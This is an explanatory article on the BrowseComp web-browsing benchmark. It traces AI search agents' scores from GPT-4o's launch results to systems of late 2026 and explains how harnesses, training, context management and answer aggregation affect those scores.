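# BrowseComp scores from GPT-4o to Deep Research and later agents

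## What does BrowseComp ask, and how did the first systems score?

BrowseComp is a benchmark that OpenAI published in April 2025 to test how well AI systems search the web. Its 1,266 questions cover subjects such as entertainment, science, sport and history, and each has a short answer that is hard to find but easy to check. At its release, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o answered fewer than 1% of the questions correctly, while Deep Research, the company's product for long web investigations, answered 51.5%. By late 2026, the best systems answered about 92% correctly.

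OpenAI built the benchmark because older tests had become too easy. GPT-4o with a browsing tool could already answer nearly everything in SimpleQA, an earlier OpenAI set of short factual questions, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research*. OpenAI compares BrowseComp to a programming competition, which tests a skill programmers need but is very different from their daily work. Similarly, people seldom ask a search assistant questions of this kind, but the persistence needed to answer them is useful more widely.

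### How the trainers wrote the questions

Human trainers wrote every question by working backwards from the answer. They started with a fact, such as a person's name or a paper's title, and collected properties of it until the combination fitted nothing else. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark* describes how trainers picked subjects they knew well and added criteria to make a second valid answer less likely.

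OpenAI discourages people from republishing the questions, since copies on the web could leak into the training data of later models. An invented question shows the pattern:

> Which 1950s novel was written by someone who once kept a lighthouse, was translated into Danish by someone who later sat in the Danish parliament, and has a ferry named after it?

If someone proposes a title, three searches, one for each clue, will confirm it or rule it out within minutes. A person without a title has no obvious starting point, because no catalogue sorts novels by what their translators did afterwards. Going through 2,000 novels of the decade at two minutes each would take about 67 hours. A better searcher would start from the rarest clue and list the members of parliament who had worked as translators, cutting the field to a few dozen books. Much of the difficulty lies in choosing how to search. Jason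 Wei, the lead author of BrowseComp, likewise explains that solving a question often means browsing hundreds of websites, whereas a proposed answer allows a direct search on each constraint (Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*).

The trainers then checked that each question was hard enough. They confirmed that GPT-4o (with and without browsing), o1 (an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering) and an early version of Deep Research all failed it. They also ran five different Google searches and made sure that the answer was not on the first page of results.

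Accounts differ on a further check, meant to ensure that the questions were hard for people. InfoQ reports that trainers aimed for questions that would take most people more than ten minutes. An appendix to *LakeQA* (2026), a paper on a different search benchmark, describes a stricter rule, under which trainers revised any question that another person solved within ten minutes. If ten minutes was only an aim, some questions are probably easier than the rule would allow.

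Grading is simple by comparison. Each system returns an explanation, an exact answer and its confidence, and a separate language model compares the answer with the trainer's reference answer (Lee, 2025, *BrowseComp*). Accurate grading depends on correct reference answers, and OpenAI had already dropped 21 faulty questions from the original 1,287.

### How people did

OpenAI also gave the questions to trainers who had not written them. They attempted 1,255 and solved 367 (29.2%) within two hours. Of those answers, 317 (86.4%) matched the reference. For each of the other 50, the totals alone don't show whether the solver or the reference was wrong.

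People gave answers that matched the reference on 317 of 1,255 questions, about 25%. This is the human score to compare with those of AI systems, because a model earns credit only when its answer matches the reference. The 29.2% figure is higher because it counts every question for which a person believed they had the answer, whether or not it matched.

A later test with other people gave a similar result. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of questions about recent events, reports that a group of annotators solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried, using only web search and spending at least two hours on a question before giving up. Neither result is an upper limit on human ability, since someone who knew the subject of a question, or had a week to spend on it, would presumably do better.

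### Agents, harnesses and single attempts

Most systems tested on BrowseComp are agents, which are language models that work in a loop, calling tools such as web search and using the results to decide the next step. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also describes agents as working over many turns and adapting to what they find.

*WebSailor* (Li, Zhang and Yin, 2025) describes a simple version of the loop. In each round, the model writes a short thought, calls a tool and reads the result. One tool searches the web and returns ten titles, snippets and addresses for each query. The other opens a page and returns a summary focused on the model's stated goal. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer, with a limit of 30 tool calls.

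The harness is the software that gives a model its tools and prompts, sets its limits and manages its memory. Many of the limits are set in tokens, the word pieces that a language model reads and writes. A model also has a context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, and every page an agent reads uses up some of it. In the harness for *LiveBrowseComp*, an agent may take up to 250 steps and fill up to 256,000 tokens of context. When it reaches either limit, the software prompts it to answer from what it has gathered so far. Two laboratories can get different scores for the same model if one lets it search for longer or gives it better tools.

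Outside researchers have the most freedom to build their own harness around an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is one example.

The usual score is pass@1, the share of questions answered correctly when each gets a single attempt. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may fail a question once and solve it the next time. Pass@4 counts a question as solved if any of four attempts is right, so the same model scores higher on it than on pass@1.

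### The launch scores

Most of OpenAI's launch figures reappear in later papers. *BrowseMaster* (Pang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) lists 0.6% for GPT-4o without browsing and 9.9% for o1. Li and colleagues cite OpenAI's publication for GPT-4o's 1.9% with browsing. Both papers list 51.5% for Deep Research, as does Weights & Biases. OpenAI reported 0.9% for GPT-4.5, a later general-purpose model; Weights & Biases describes that score only as near zero.

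| System | Web access | Score | Correct answers out of 1,266 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 0.6% | about 8 | Pang and colleagues; Li and colleagues |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 0.9% | about 11 | Weights & Biases, as "near-zero" |
| GPT-4o with browsing | Yes | 1.9% | about 24 | Li and colleagues |
| o1 | No | 9.9% | about 125 | Pang and colleagues |
| Deep Research | Yes | 51.5% | about 652 | Weights & Biases; Pang and colleagues; Li and colleagues |

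GPT-4o answered about 16 more BrowseComp questions correctly with browsing than without it. The model could clearly use a search tool, since it did so well on SimpleQA with one, but it seems to have been unable to plan a long search and change course when a line of inquiry failed.

In *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents*, Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof (2025) tested Open Deep Research, a freely available system that writes one query, opens the top result and answers from that page. It solved none of 60 sampled BrowseComp questions, and commercial systems from Anthropic and Google also scored zero on the sample. The researchers then changed Open Deep Research to break the question into parts, search repeatedly and collect evidence as it went, and the new version solved 6 of the 60. With only 60 questions, though, a system that could solve 5% of BrowseComp would still score zero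 about one time in twenty.

A BrowseComp score reflects both the information a model learned in training and its ability to find answers on the web. Without web access, o1 answered about one question in ten, five times as many as GPT-4o did with access. It could only recall candidates from its training and test them against the clues, so some of these facts were already in the model, however hard they were to find on the web. Newer models can answer many more questions without searching. In the tests for *LiveBrowseComp*, the open-weight model MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions with all tools removed, although that figure is a pass@4 and the instructions encouraged guessing.

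GPT-4o and o1 differ in more than reasoning, so a cleaner comparison tests the same model with and without browsing. Li and colleagues report this comparison for two reasoning models. With browsing, OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 6.1% to 26.3%, and DeepSeek-R1 from 2.0% to 9.5%. These gains of 20.2 and 7.5 points are much larger than GPT-4o's 1.3, but the ratios are closer, at roughly 4.3 and 4.8 against 3.2 for GPT-4o. Browsing may multiply what a model can already do by reasoning and recall, in which case GPT-4o gained few points because it started near zero. Three models are weak evidence for this, and GPT-4o's ratio is based on about 8 correct answers without browsing and 24 with it.

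The harness also matters a good deal. Pang and colleagues used two versions of DeepSeek-R1, one to plan the search and the other to carry it out by writing code that ran many queries at once. Their system scored 30% on a random sample of 200 questions, about three times DeepSeek-R1's score in the simpler loop. Part of that gain may come from planning with the newer version of the model.

Deep Research scored about twice as high as the human trainers. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes the model as an early version of o3, the successor to o1, optimised for browsing. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns good grades. The tasks required it to search, click, scroll and read files, and some had definite answers that a grader could check. BrowseComp questions also have answers that can be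 checked, and Weights & Biases reports that OpenAI trained the model specifically for tasks like these.

Deep Research's lead of about 42 points over o1 has at least three possible causes: better reasoning, access to the web, and practice at this kind of search. Their effects can't be separated using the launch scores, because none of those scores is for the same model with browsing but without the special training. The closest comparison is o4-mini's 26.3%, which suggests that a general reasoning model with ordinary search tools could reach about half of Deep Research's score. But o4-mini is a different, smaller model, and it ran in a third-party harness.

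Lee concluded from Deep Research's special training that its score of 51.5% was more like an upper bound than a figure to compare other models with. Later systems scored higher, and even at launch OpenAI could raise the score by combining several attempts at each question. Lee's concern about comparison still applies when one model has been trained on similar tasks and the others have not.

The way the trainers selected questions also affects the scores. They kept only questions that GPT-4o, o1 and an early Deep Research had failed, yet all three systems scored above zero. Chance can explain this. For example, a model with an 80% chance of solving each of 50 draft questions and a 20% chance of solving each of 50 others would average 50% on the full set. If the trainers tried each question once and discarded those the model got right, about 10 of the easier questions and 40 of the harder ones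 would remain, and the same model would average 32% on them.

The effect also appears in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Questions that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly were discarded, and others were later added without that filter. Models of the GPT-3 family do significantly better on the unfiltered questions, according to *Benchmark Inflation* (2024).

The distortion is probably small for GPT-4o, because models that played no part in the selection did almost as badly without browsing. Li and colleagues list 1.5% for GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, and 2.0% for DeepSeek-R1. The distortion could be larger for o1 and Deep Research, which were strong enough to have solved many draft questions and so caused them to be discarded, but nobody can measure it without those drafts. Later systems were not used in this selection, so part of their lead over the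 launch scores comes from how the trainers chose the questions.

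## How did scores rise between 2025 and late 2026?

OpenAI released its next two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, on 16 April 2025, days after BrowseComp. *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (OpenAI, 2025) described them as the company's first reasoning models that could combine web search with other tools, such as running Python code. On BrowseComp, o3 scored 49.7%, close to the 51.5% scored by Deep Research, the version of o3 optimised for browsing. This suggests that Deep Research's special training mattered less than the launch scores implied. OpenAI had also used reinforcement learning to teach o3 when to use its tools, so the result doesn't show that a model can search well without training in tool use.

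The table shows how scores rose from there. Many of the figures come from a leaderboard where Steel.dev, which makes browser software for AI agents, collects scores that developers announce. For o4-mini, the table uses the 28.3% in Alibaba's *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) instead of the leaderboard's 51.5%, which is identical to Deep Research's score and may be a copying error.

| Date | System | Developer | Weights | Score | Setup |
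|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | Closed | 49.7% | Browsing and Python |
| Apr 2025 | o4-mini | OpenAI | Closed | 28.3% | Browsing and Python |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | DeepSeek | Open | 8.9% | Search agent with a fixed workflow |
| Jul 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI | Closed | 68.9% | Visual browser, text browser and terminal |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | Closed | 54.9% | Thinking mode, search and browsing |
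| Aug 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek | Open | 30.0% | Thinking mode, search agent |
| Sep 2025 | Tongyi DeepResearch | Alibaba | Open | 43.4% | Up to 128 tool calls, 128,000-token context, average of three runs |
| Nov 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | Open | 60.2% | Up to 300 steps, 256,000-token context |
| Dec 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | Open | 51.4% | Thinking mode, pass@1 |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | Closed | 65.8% | Thinking mode |
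| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | Closed | 77.9% | Pro version |
| Feb 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Closed | 85.9% | Search, Python and browsing |
| Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | Closed | 82.7% | Extra-high reasoning effort |
| Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | Closed | 89.3% | Pro version |
| Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Closed | 84.4% | Extra-high reasoning effort |
| Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | Closed | 90.1% | Pro version, extra-high reasoning effort |
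| Apr 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Open | 83.4% | Maximum thinking setting, pass@1 |
| By Jul 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Closed | 90.4% | Best score at any effort setting |
| Jul 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Closed | 90.8% | Maximum effort, 10-million-token budget |
| Autumn 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Closed | 91.5% | Best score at any effort setting |
| Dec 2026 | DR-Tulu2-4B | Allen Institute for AI and universities | Open | 44.6% | Trained only in simulated search |

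OpenAI's standard models give the cleanest comparison over time because the developer and general type of system stay the same. Excluding the Pro versions, which use more computation on each question, scores rose from 54.9% for GPT-5 to 65.8% for GPT-5.2 and 82.7% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports the last two figures together. GPT-5 failed about 571 of the 1,266 questions, and GPT-6 Astra failed about 108. Most of the rise therefore came in the seven months after August 2025.

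The leading systems now differ very little. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* puts the new model 1.1 points above GPT-5.6 Sol, or about 14 questions. Its lead over Claude Opus 5, which scored 90.8% in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), is about nine questions. Chance could shift a single run by that much. OpenAI also reports each model's best result at any effort setting, which slightly favours a model tested at several settings.

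No published BrowseComp scores were found for the newest closed models (GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4). Leaderboards list three recent open-weight models near the top: Kimi K3 (91.2%), Kimi K3.1 Pro (92.1%) and Atria Dawn Preview (92.5%). The table omits them because no developer's report was found that confirms the figures or explains the setups.

### Why GPT-5 scored below ChatGPT agent

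GPT-5 came out about three weeks after ChatGPT agent and scored 14 points lower. Steel.dev's leaderboard and an article from the United Nations University both give GPT-5's score as 54.9%, so a copying error is unlikely to explain the gap.

The two scores come from different kinds of system. ChatGPT agent was a product that gave a model its own virtual computer. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) presents it as a combination of Deep Research and Operator, an earlier agent that could click, scroll and type on websites. Deep Research was good at analysing what it read but couldn't interact with a site to refine its results. ChatGPT agent could choose between a visual browser, a faster text browser, a terminal for running commands and direct connections to other software. It could also download a file in the browser, process it in the terminal and view the result without losing track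 of the task. GPT-5's score is for a general-purpose model in its thinking mode, with search and browsing tools.

The extra tools would help with some BrowseComp questions. Suppose a clue concerns a member of parliament who once worked as a translator, and the parliament's website has a search form for former occupations. An agent that can fill in the form gets a short list of names. It may never find that list using only a search engine and the pages it returns, because many form results have no fixed address for a search engine to index.

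Training may also have contributed, as ChatGPT agent inherited Deep Research's specialisation in long searches. But o3 had almost matched Deep Research without that specialisation, so training probably doesn't account for all 14 points. ChatGPT agent may also have worked longer on each question. OpenAI's announcement doesn't state a limit on steps or tokens for its BrowseComp run, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each cause contributed.

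The gap is therefore weak evidence about which underlying model was better, but it shows how much a general model could still gain from a better search setup in mid-2025. OpenAI's standard models did not overtake ChatGPT agent until early 2026, when GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, scored 77.3%.

### How far open-weight models trailed

One way to measure how far open-weight models lagged is to find when a closed system first reached the same score. DeepSeek-R1-0528's 8.9% came less than two months after OpenAI published o1's 9.9%, although o1 had no web access. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Tongyi DeepResearch came about four and five months, respectively, after Deep Research's score was published. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* dates that model's release to 6 November 2025, just under four months after ChatGPT agent passed Kimi K2 Thinking's score. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 83.4% came about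 two months after Gemini 3.1 Pro's 85.9%.

These figures probably understate the lag. Deep Research was available from February 2025, two months before the benchmark existed, so the lags behind it should arguably be two months longer. The jumps in closed systems' scores are a larger problem. Kimi K2 Thinking is counted as four months behind ChatGPT agent, even though it scored almost nine points less.

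The gap can also be measured in reverse, by how long open-weight models took to match each closed record. Kimi K2 Thinking beat Deep Research's 51.5% after about seven months. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 beat ChatGPT agent's 68.9% after about six, scoring 74.9% as a single agent in January 2026. For someone waiting for an open-weight equivalent of a particular closed system, six or seven months is the better guide to that period.

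The gap between open-weight and closed models seems to have narrowed since. DeepSeek's models rose from 8.9% to 83.4% in eleven months, with intermediate scores of 30.0%, 40.1% and 51.4%. If the unconfirmed scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Atria Dawn Preview are right, open-weight models have now caught up with the best closed ones on this benchmark.

### How Alibaba trained Tongyi DeepResearch

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose little about how they trained their models to search. Open-weight developers explain more, and Alibaba's Tongyi Lab gives one of the fullest accounts. The lab started from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a model that has 30.5 billion parameters and uses 3.3 billion of them for each token. The base model had learned to predict text, but its training data contained few examples of long searches.

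The lab first needed many difficult questions with known answers. People write such questions slowly, so the lab used software to generate them. The software searched the web, moving at random between related people, places and works, and built a graph of the connections. It then added tables from real websites and turned small parts of this material into questions and answers.

The software then made each question harder by making it vaguer. To take an invented example, "Which novel did Anna Holm translate?" could become "Which novel did a future member of parliament translate?" Many people might fit the new description until another clue rules some of them out. The researchers treated such changes as a set of basic operations, which let them control the difficulty, remove shortcuts and check that the answer was still correct.

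The results resemble BrowseComp's own questions, so Tongyi DeepResearch, like Deep Research, had a great deal of practice at this type of search.

The second step was further pretraining. The model continued to predict the next token, but much of the text now showed agents breaking a question into parts, choosing a first action, drawing conclusions from messy search results and deciding between possible next steps. Models working from memory or in simulated settings produced most of this material, which was much cheaper than searching the live web. The lab began with passages of up to 32,000 tokens and later raised the limit to 128,000 so that the model could learn from long investigations. It also mixed in some ordinary text to preserve the model's general abilities.

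The lab then fine-tuned its model on complete attempts at the synthetic questions. Strong open-weight models generated these attempts, and the lab kept only the high-quality ones. Some examples included the agent's entire history at each step. Others included only the question, a running summary of the agent's findings and the latest tool result, which prepared the model for searches too long to fit in its context window.

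Imitation teaches a model to repeat methods that others have used, but gives it little reason to find better ones. The last major step was therefore reinforcement learning. The model made several attempts at each question and received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. In its basic form, the method then calculates an advantage for each attempt:

advantage = reward for this attempt − average reward for all attempts at the question

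Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training makes the choices in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

For this reason, the lab removed questions that the model always or never solved. As the model improved, the software replaced questions that had become too easy with harder ones that the model had begun to solve occasionally. The researchers also ignored some failed attempts, such as those that ran out of space before giving an answer, because learning from every failed attempt could make training collapse.

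Unreliable search tools also made training difficult, because the model may receive a reward of 0 for a sensible decision if a search service fails. The team developed its methods on an offline copy of Wikipedia before moving to the live web, where its software stored results, retried failed calls and switched to backup services. The team concluded that good data and a stable environment mattered more than the choice of learning algorithm. Finally, it averaged the parameters of several versions of the model that had different strengths.

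Tongyi DeepResearch scored 43.4%, while WebSailor-72B, an agent the same lab had published about two months earlier, scored 12.0%. Size can't explain the improvement, since the newer model is less than half as large. Another of the lab's agents, AgentFounder-30B, used the same approach to further pretraining as Tongyi DeepResearch and scored 39.9%. The pretraining step may therefore have produced much of the gain, but the three agents differ in other ways too.

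### What Moonshot did differently

Moonshot AI built Kimi K2 Thinking as a general model for reasoning, programming and writing as well as search. According to the model card reproduced by FriendliAI, the company trained it end to end to alternate between reasoning and tool calls. After each search result, the model can reconsider its tentative answer before choosing its next search.

Alibaba's researchers list 14.1% for the original Kimi K2 in a simple search loop and 60.2% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Training wasn't the only difference between the two models. In the setup described in Kimi's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*, the newer model could take up to 300 steps, with up to 24,000 tokens of reasoning at each. In principle, that allows 7.2 million tokens of reasoning on one question, about 28 times what fits in its context window. When the window fills up, the harness hides the results of earlier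 tool calls so that the model can continue.

Moonshot also made these long runs faster. In the later stages of training, it prepared the model to work with most of its parameters stored in four bits each, which roughly doubled the speed at which it produced text. The 60.2% score comes from this compressed version. Moonshot combined training for long sequences of tool calls with a general model much larger than the small, single-purpose one Alibaba had trained.

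### A small agent trained in a simulated web

Reinforcement learning on the live web is slow and expensive because a single attempt may need hundreds of searches. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues avoid most of that time and expense by preparing a local substitute for the web in advance. Their December 2026 agent, DR-Tulu2-4B, has 4 billion parameters and scored 44.6% on BrowseComp.

The method starts with a collection of documents and as few as 100 seeds, such as names or users' queries. From each seed, a research agent explores the collection, gathers facts and writes a question along with a way to check the answer. The software then predicts which searches another agent would make to answer the question, including unhelpful ones. It downloads pages for those searches once and adds them to the collection. During training, the new agent searches only this local collection.

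Simulation cut search fees for the same training from $4,548 to $17.52, and the average time spent waiting for searches during an attempt from 186 seconds to 0.8 seconds. The agent's skills also carried over to the real web, where its average accuracy in the researchers' comparison was 27.5% before training, 35.4% after training on live search and 38.2% after training in simulation.

They also found that agents trained with a weaker search engine became more persistent than agents trained with a stronger one, and later did better on the live web. A plausible reason is that a weak search engine often misses the right page at first, so the agent earns its reward only if it learns to rephrase the query and try again.

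DR-Tulu2-4B's training was also simpler than Tongyi DeepResearch's. Chen and colleagues started from Qwen3.5-4B, a small general model from Alibaba, and used only reinforcement learning, without first training it to imitate a stronger model. DR-Tulu2-4B scores slightly above Tongyi DeepResearch's 43.4% with less than a seventh of the parameters. The smaller size mainly saves memory, because Tongyi DeepResearch uses only 3.3 billion parameters at a time. Part of the improvement also comes from Qwen3.5-4B, a newer base model than the one Alibaba's researchers had in 2025.

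DR-Tulu2-4B averages 49.3 across ten research benchmarks, within a point of Qwen3.5-397B, a general model almost 100 times its size. On BrowseComp, however, Qwen3.5-397B appears to lead by at least 24 points. Steel.dev lists it at 69.0% with a simple way of condensing its earlier work and 78.6% with a more effective one. Those scores come from a different harness, which may account for part of the gap, but a gap this large suggests that model size still helps considerably with this kind of search.

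## How much does more computation per question help?

Qwen3.5-397B's two scores suggest that the way an agent handles its earlier work affects how much test-time compute (computation used to answer a question rather than to train the system) it can use. A developer can add compute by letting one attempt run longer, running several separate attempts and choosing among their answers, or having several agents share the work.

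### Longer attempts

An agent's context window limits how long it can search. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), gives the model's window as 128,000 tokens and estimates that at least a fifth of the model's BrowseComp attempts needed more. Context management lets an agent keep searching past the limit by summarising or discarding earlier work.

Anthropic calls its version context compaction. In the tests of Claude Opus 4.6, whenever the context reached 50,000 tokens, the model summarised its work so far and continued the search with the summary in place of the full history. A separate budget capped the total tokens the model could use on one question. The model was told the cap and had to submit an answer on reaching it.

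Anthropic raised this budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens, and accuracy improved meaningfully. The model used less than the limit on most questions, but the higher limit made a substantial difference on very hard ones. Average use therefore rises by a smaller factor than the limit does. For example, if 90 of 100 questions took 500,000 tokens each and the other ten used everything available, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens would raise average use from 550,000 to 1.45 million, which is less than three times as much.

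The benefit of more computation depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 gained from a larger budget, but the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. Sonnet 4.5 may have settled early on wrong answers or kept repeating failed searches, which a larger budget can't fix. Opus 4.6 also used its budget better than Opus 4.5, scoring 20 points higher at equal average token use. Not every kind of extra computation helps. Anthropic turned off Opus 4.6's thinking mode for BrowseComp because the model scored higher without it.

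For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic moved the point at which compaction starts to 200,000 tokens and plotted accuracy against the average cost of a question. For one curve, it raised the token budget from 1 million to 10 million. For another, it kept the budget at 10 million and raised the model's effort setting from low to maximum. Opus 5 scored higher than every other Claude model at the same average cost. The comparison is slightly uneven, because Opus 5 used an unreleased effort setting for the budget curve and some of the older models' costs are estimates.

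### Summarising or starting again

DeepSeek tested three ways to free up space when an attempt had filled 80% of the context window: summarising the history, deleting the first 75% of the tool calls, or deleting all of them. Summarising raised the BrowseComp score from 51.4% to at most 60.2%, with an average of 364 steps per question. Deleting all the tool calls ("discard-all") raised it to 67.6% and used steps more efficiently.

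*QuarkMedSearch* (2026), which describes a search agent for medicine, offers an explanation for why an agent does better after losing everything it has found: an agent often fills its context window because it chose a poor plan early and kept following it. A summary may preserve that plan, while discard-all leaves only the question and a short description of the task. After a reset, an agent that had been checking the novels of the 1950s one by one might start from a list of Danish members of parliament instead.

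*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on another open-weight model, likens discard-all to making several attempts, because the model reasons from scratch after each reset until it finds an answer it can verify. On 200 BrowseComp questions, discard-all scored 66.0% and summarising scored 57.0%. But discard-all took 302 steps and summarising took only 131, so extra searching may explain part of the difference. DeepSeek's comparison is better evidence for discard-all, since summarising scored lower there even with 364 steps.

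Other models improve by similar amounts. The figures for GLM-4.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, come from a model card that NVIDIA reproduces.

| System | Without context management | With context management | Gain | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51.4% | 67.6% | 16.2 points | *DeepSeek-V3.2* |
| GLM-4.7 | 52.0% | 67.5% | 15.5 points | NVIDIA |
| QuarkMedSearch | 47.0% | 57.6% | 10.6 points | *QuarkMedSearch* |

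Context management can raise scores enough to change rankings. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 51.4% without it, below Kimi K2 Thinking's 60.2% with it. When both use it, DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 67.6% and leads by 7.4 points. Kimi K2.5's 74.9% also includes context management, according to *QuarkMedSearch*.

*GLM-5* (2026) refined the method by combining discard-all with a rule that keeps only recent material in the context. It resets completely if the context still passes 32,000 tokens. The combination beat discard-all alone at every compute budget tested and reached 75.9%. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, still used plain discard-all in November, applying it at 95,000 tokens.

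*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) found that with earlier resets, fewer searches ended without a confident conclusion, but agents made more tool calls and more runs never finished.

The right amount of context to keep may also depend on the agent. *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) describes a system that learns to manage a particular agent's context. It kept an average of about 1,900 tokens for a DeepSeek model, 3,400 for Kimi, 5,200 for Qwen and 7,000 for GLM. The agents' scores without context management rose in the same order. Stronger agents can apparently reason reliably over more raw material, so they need to discard less evidence, but four agents are too few to establish this as a rule.

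Context management may also help less on harder questions. In *LoHoSearch* (2026), which introduces a more difficult search benchmark, discard-all and a final answer check together added 14.0 points to a DeepSeek model's BrowseComp score but only 6.8 points to its score on the new benchmark. That was still a large relative gain, from about 10% to 16.8%.

### Several independent attempts

Separate attempts at a question often follow different paths and end in different answers. Answer aggregation then selects one final answer. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FINEVERIFY*, compare several rules for doing so:

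- Majority voting selects the answer that the most attempts gave.
- Confidence-weighted voting adds up the confidence the model stated each time it gave an answer, and selects the answer with the highest total.
- Best-of-N selects the answer from the single most confident of N attempts.

Pass@k, which extends pass@4 to any number of attempts, is the score a perfect selection rule would get. Gupta, Wolters and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoWeb*, estimate it from m attempts at a question, of which c are correct:

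pass@k = 1 − C(m−c, k) / C(m, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that all k attempts drawn from the m are wrong. The benchmark score is the average of the result over all questions.

Suppose an agent tries the question about the lighthouse keeper's novel eight times:

| Answer | Attempts | Confidence | Total confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct novel | 3 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 2.4 |
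| Wrong novel A | 4 | 0.4 each | 1.6 |
| Wrong novel B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Majority voting selects novel A, by four votes to three. Confidence-weighted voting selects the correct novel, by 2.4 to 1.6, and so does best-of-N, because the most confident attempt is correct. Pass@2 is 1 − C(5, 2)/C(8, 2) = 1 − 10/28, or about 0.64. On this question, majority voting does worse than picking one attempt at random, which would be right 37.5% of the time.

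Confidence can be useful even if the model is overconfident. A model that states 90% confidence but is right half the time estimates its accuracy poorly, but best-of-N still works if correct attempts get higher confidence than wrong ones. Weighted voting can fail even then, because it adds up the confidences for each answer. Suppose the same model stated confidences of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 for the correct novel, 0.90 all four times it chose novel A, and 0.85 for novel B. Best-of-N would pick the correct novel, but novel A would win the weighted vote by 3.60 to 2.94.

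Zhao and colleagues tested these rules with GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which pairs BrowseComp questions with a fixed collection of documents. Each rule chose from the same four attempts. FineVerify, their own method, splits a question into requirements, about 13 on average, looks for evidence that an answer meets each one, and selects the answer with the largest share of supported requirements.

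| Method | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 49.5% | 42.5–56.5% |
| Majority voting | 49.5% | 42.5–56.5% |
| Confidence-weighted voting | 57.5% | 50.5–64.0% |
| Best-of-N | 59.5% | 52.5–66.0% |
| FineVerify | 60.5% | 53.5–67.0% |

The intervals overlap because the sample is small, but they overstate the uncertainty about differences between the methods, since all the methods used the same questions and attempts. In a second sample of 150 questions, the order was similar: 53.3% for a single attempt, 56.0% for majority voting, 62.0% for weighted voting, 62.7% for best-of-N and 64.0% for FineVerify. This is fairly good evidence that confidence helps, but the gaps between the last three methods are too small to rank them.

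When at least one of GPT-5-mini's four attempts was correct, best-of-N selected a correct one 97.6% of the time. Always selecting a correct attempt when there was one would have scored only about 61%, so further progress depended mainly on finding correct answers to more questions. With 16 attempts, FineVerify reached 70.0%, while majority voting's score barely changed.

Selection was harder with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, perhaps partly because its wrong answers look convincing. Best-of-N succeeded 90.7% of the time with this model. In a small sample, FineVerify judged that Gemini's wrong answers met 81% of the requirements, compared with 43% for GPT-5-mini's. Selection may also be harder on BrowseComp itself, which uses the live web. On a different benchmark with live search, best-of-N with GPT-5-mini succeeded 87.9% of the time.

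The extra attempts raised the cost of a BrowseComp-Plus question from $0.09 to $0.34. FineVerify's checks brought it to $0.44, so most of the added expense came from searching again.

DeepSeek also tried running several attempts and selecting the one with the fewest steps, which requires no confidence scores. This can work if an agent tends to stop soon after finding the right answer and to keep searching when it can't find it. The method scored about as well as discard-all but needed many more steps in total.

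### Agents that share the work

Independent attempts often repeat the same searches. *Argus* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to avoid this. Agents called Searchers look for evidence, and another called the Navigator records it in a graph that links each claim to the evidence for and against it. The Navigator then looks for gaps and contradictions, sends Searchers to resolve them, and finally answers from the graph alone.

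The researchers compared Argus with majority voting on BrowseComp, using three different models as the Searcher:

| Searcher | Single attempt | Majority vote of eight | Argus with eight initial Searchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argus's own 35-billion-parameter Searcher | 55.0% | 56.2% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Max | 64.0% | 60.0% | 78.5% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 70.2% | 67.0% | 82.4% |

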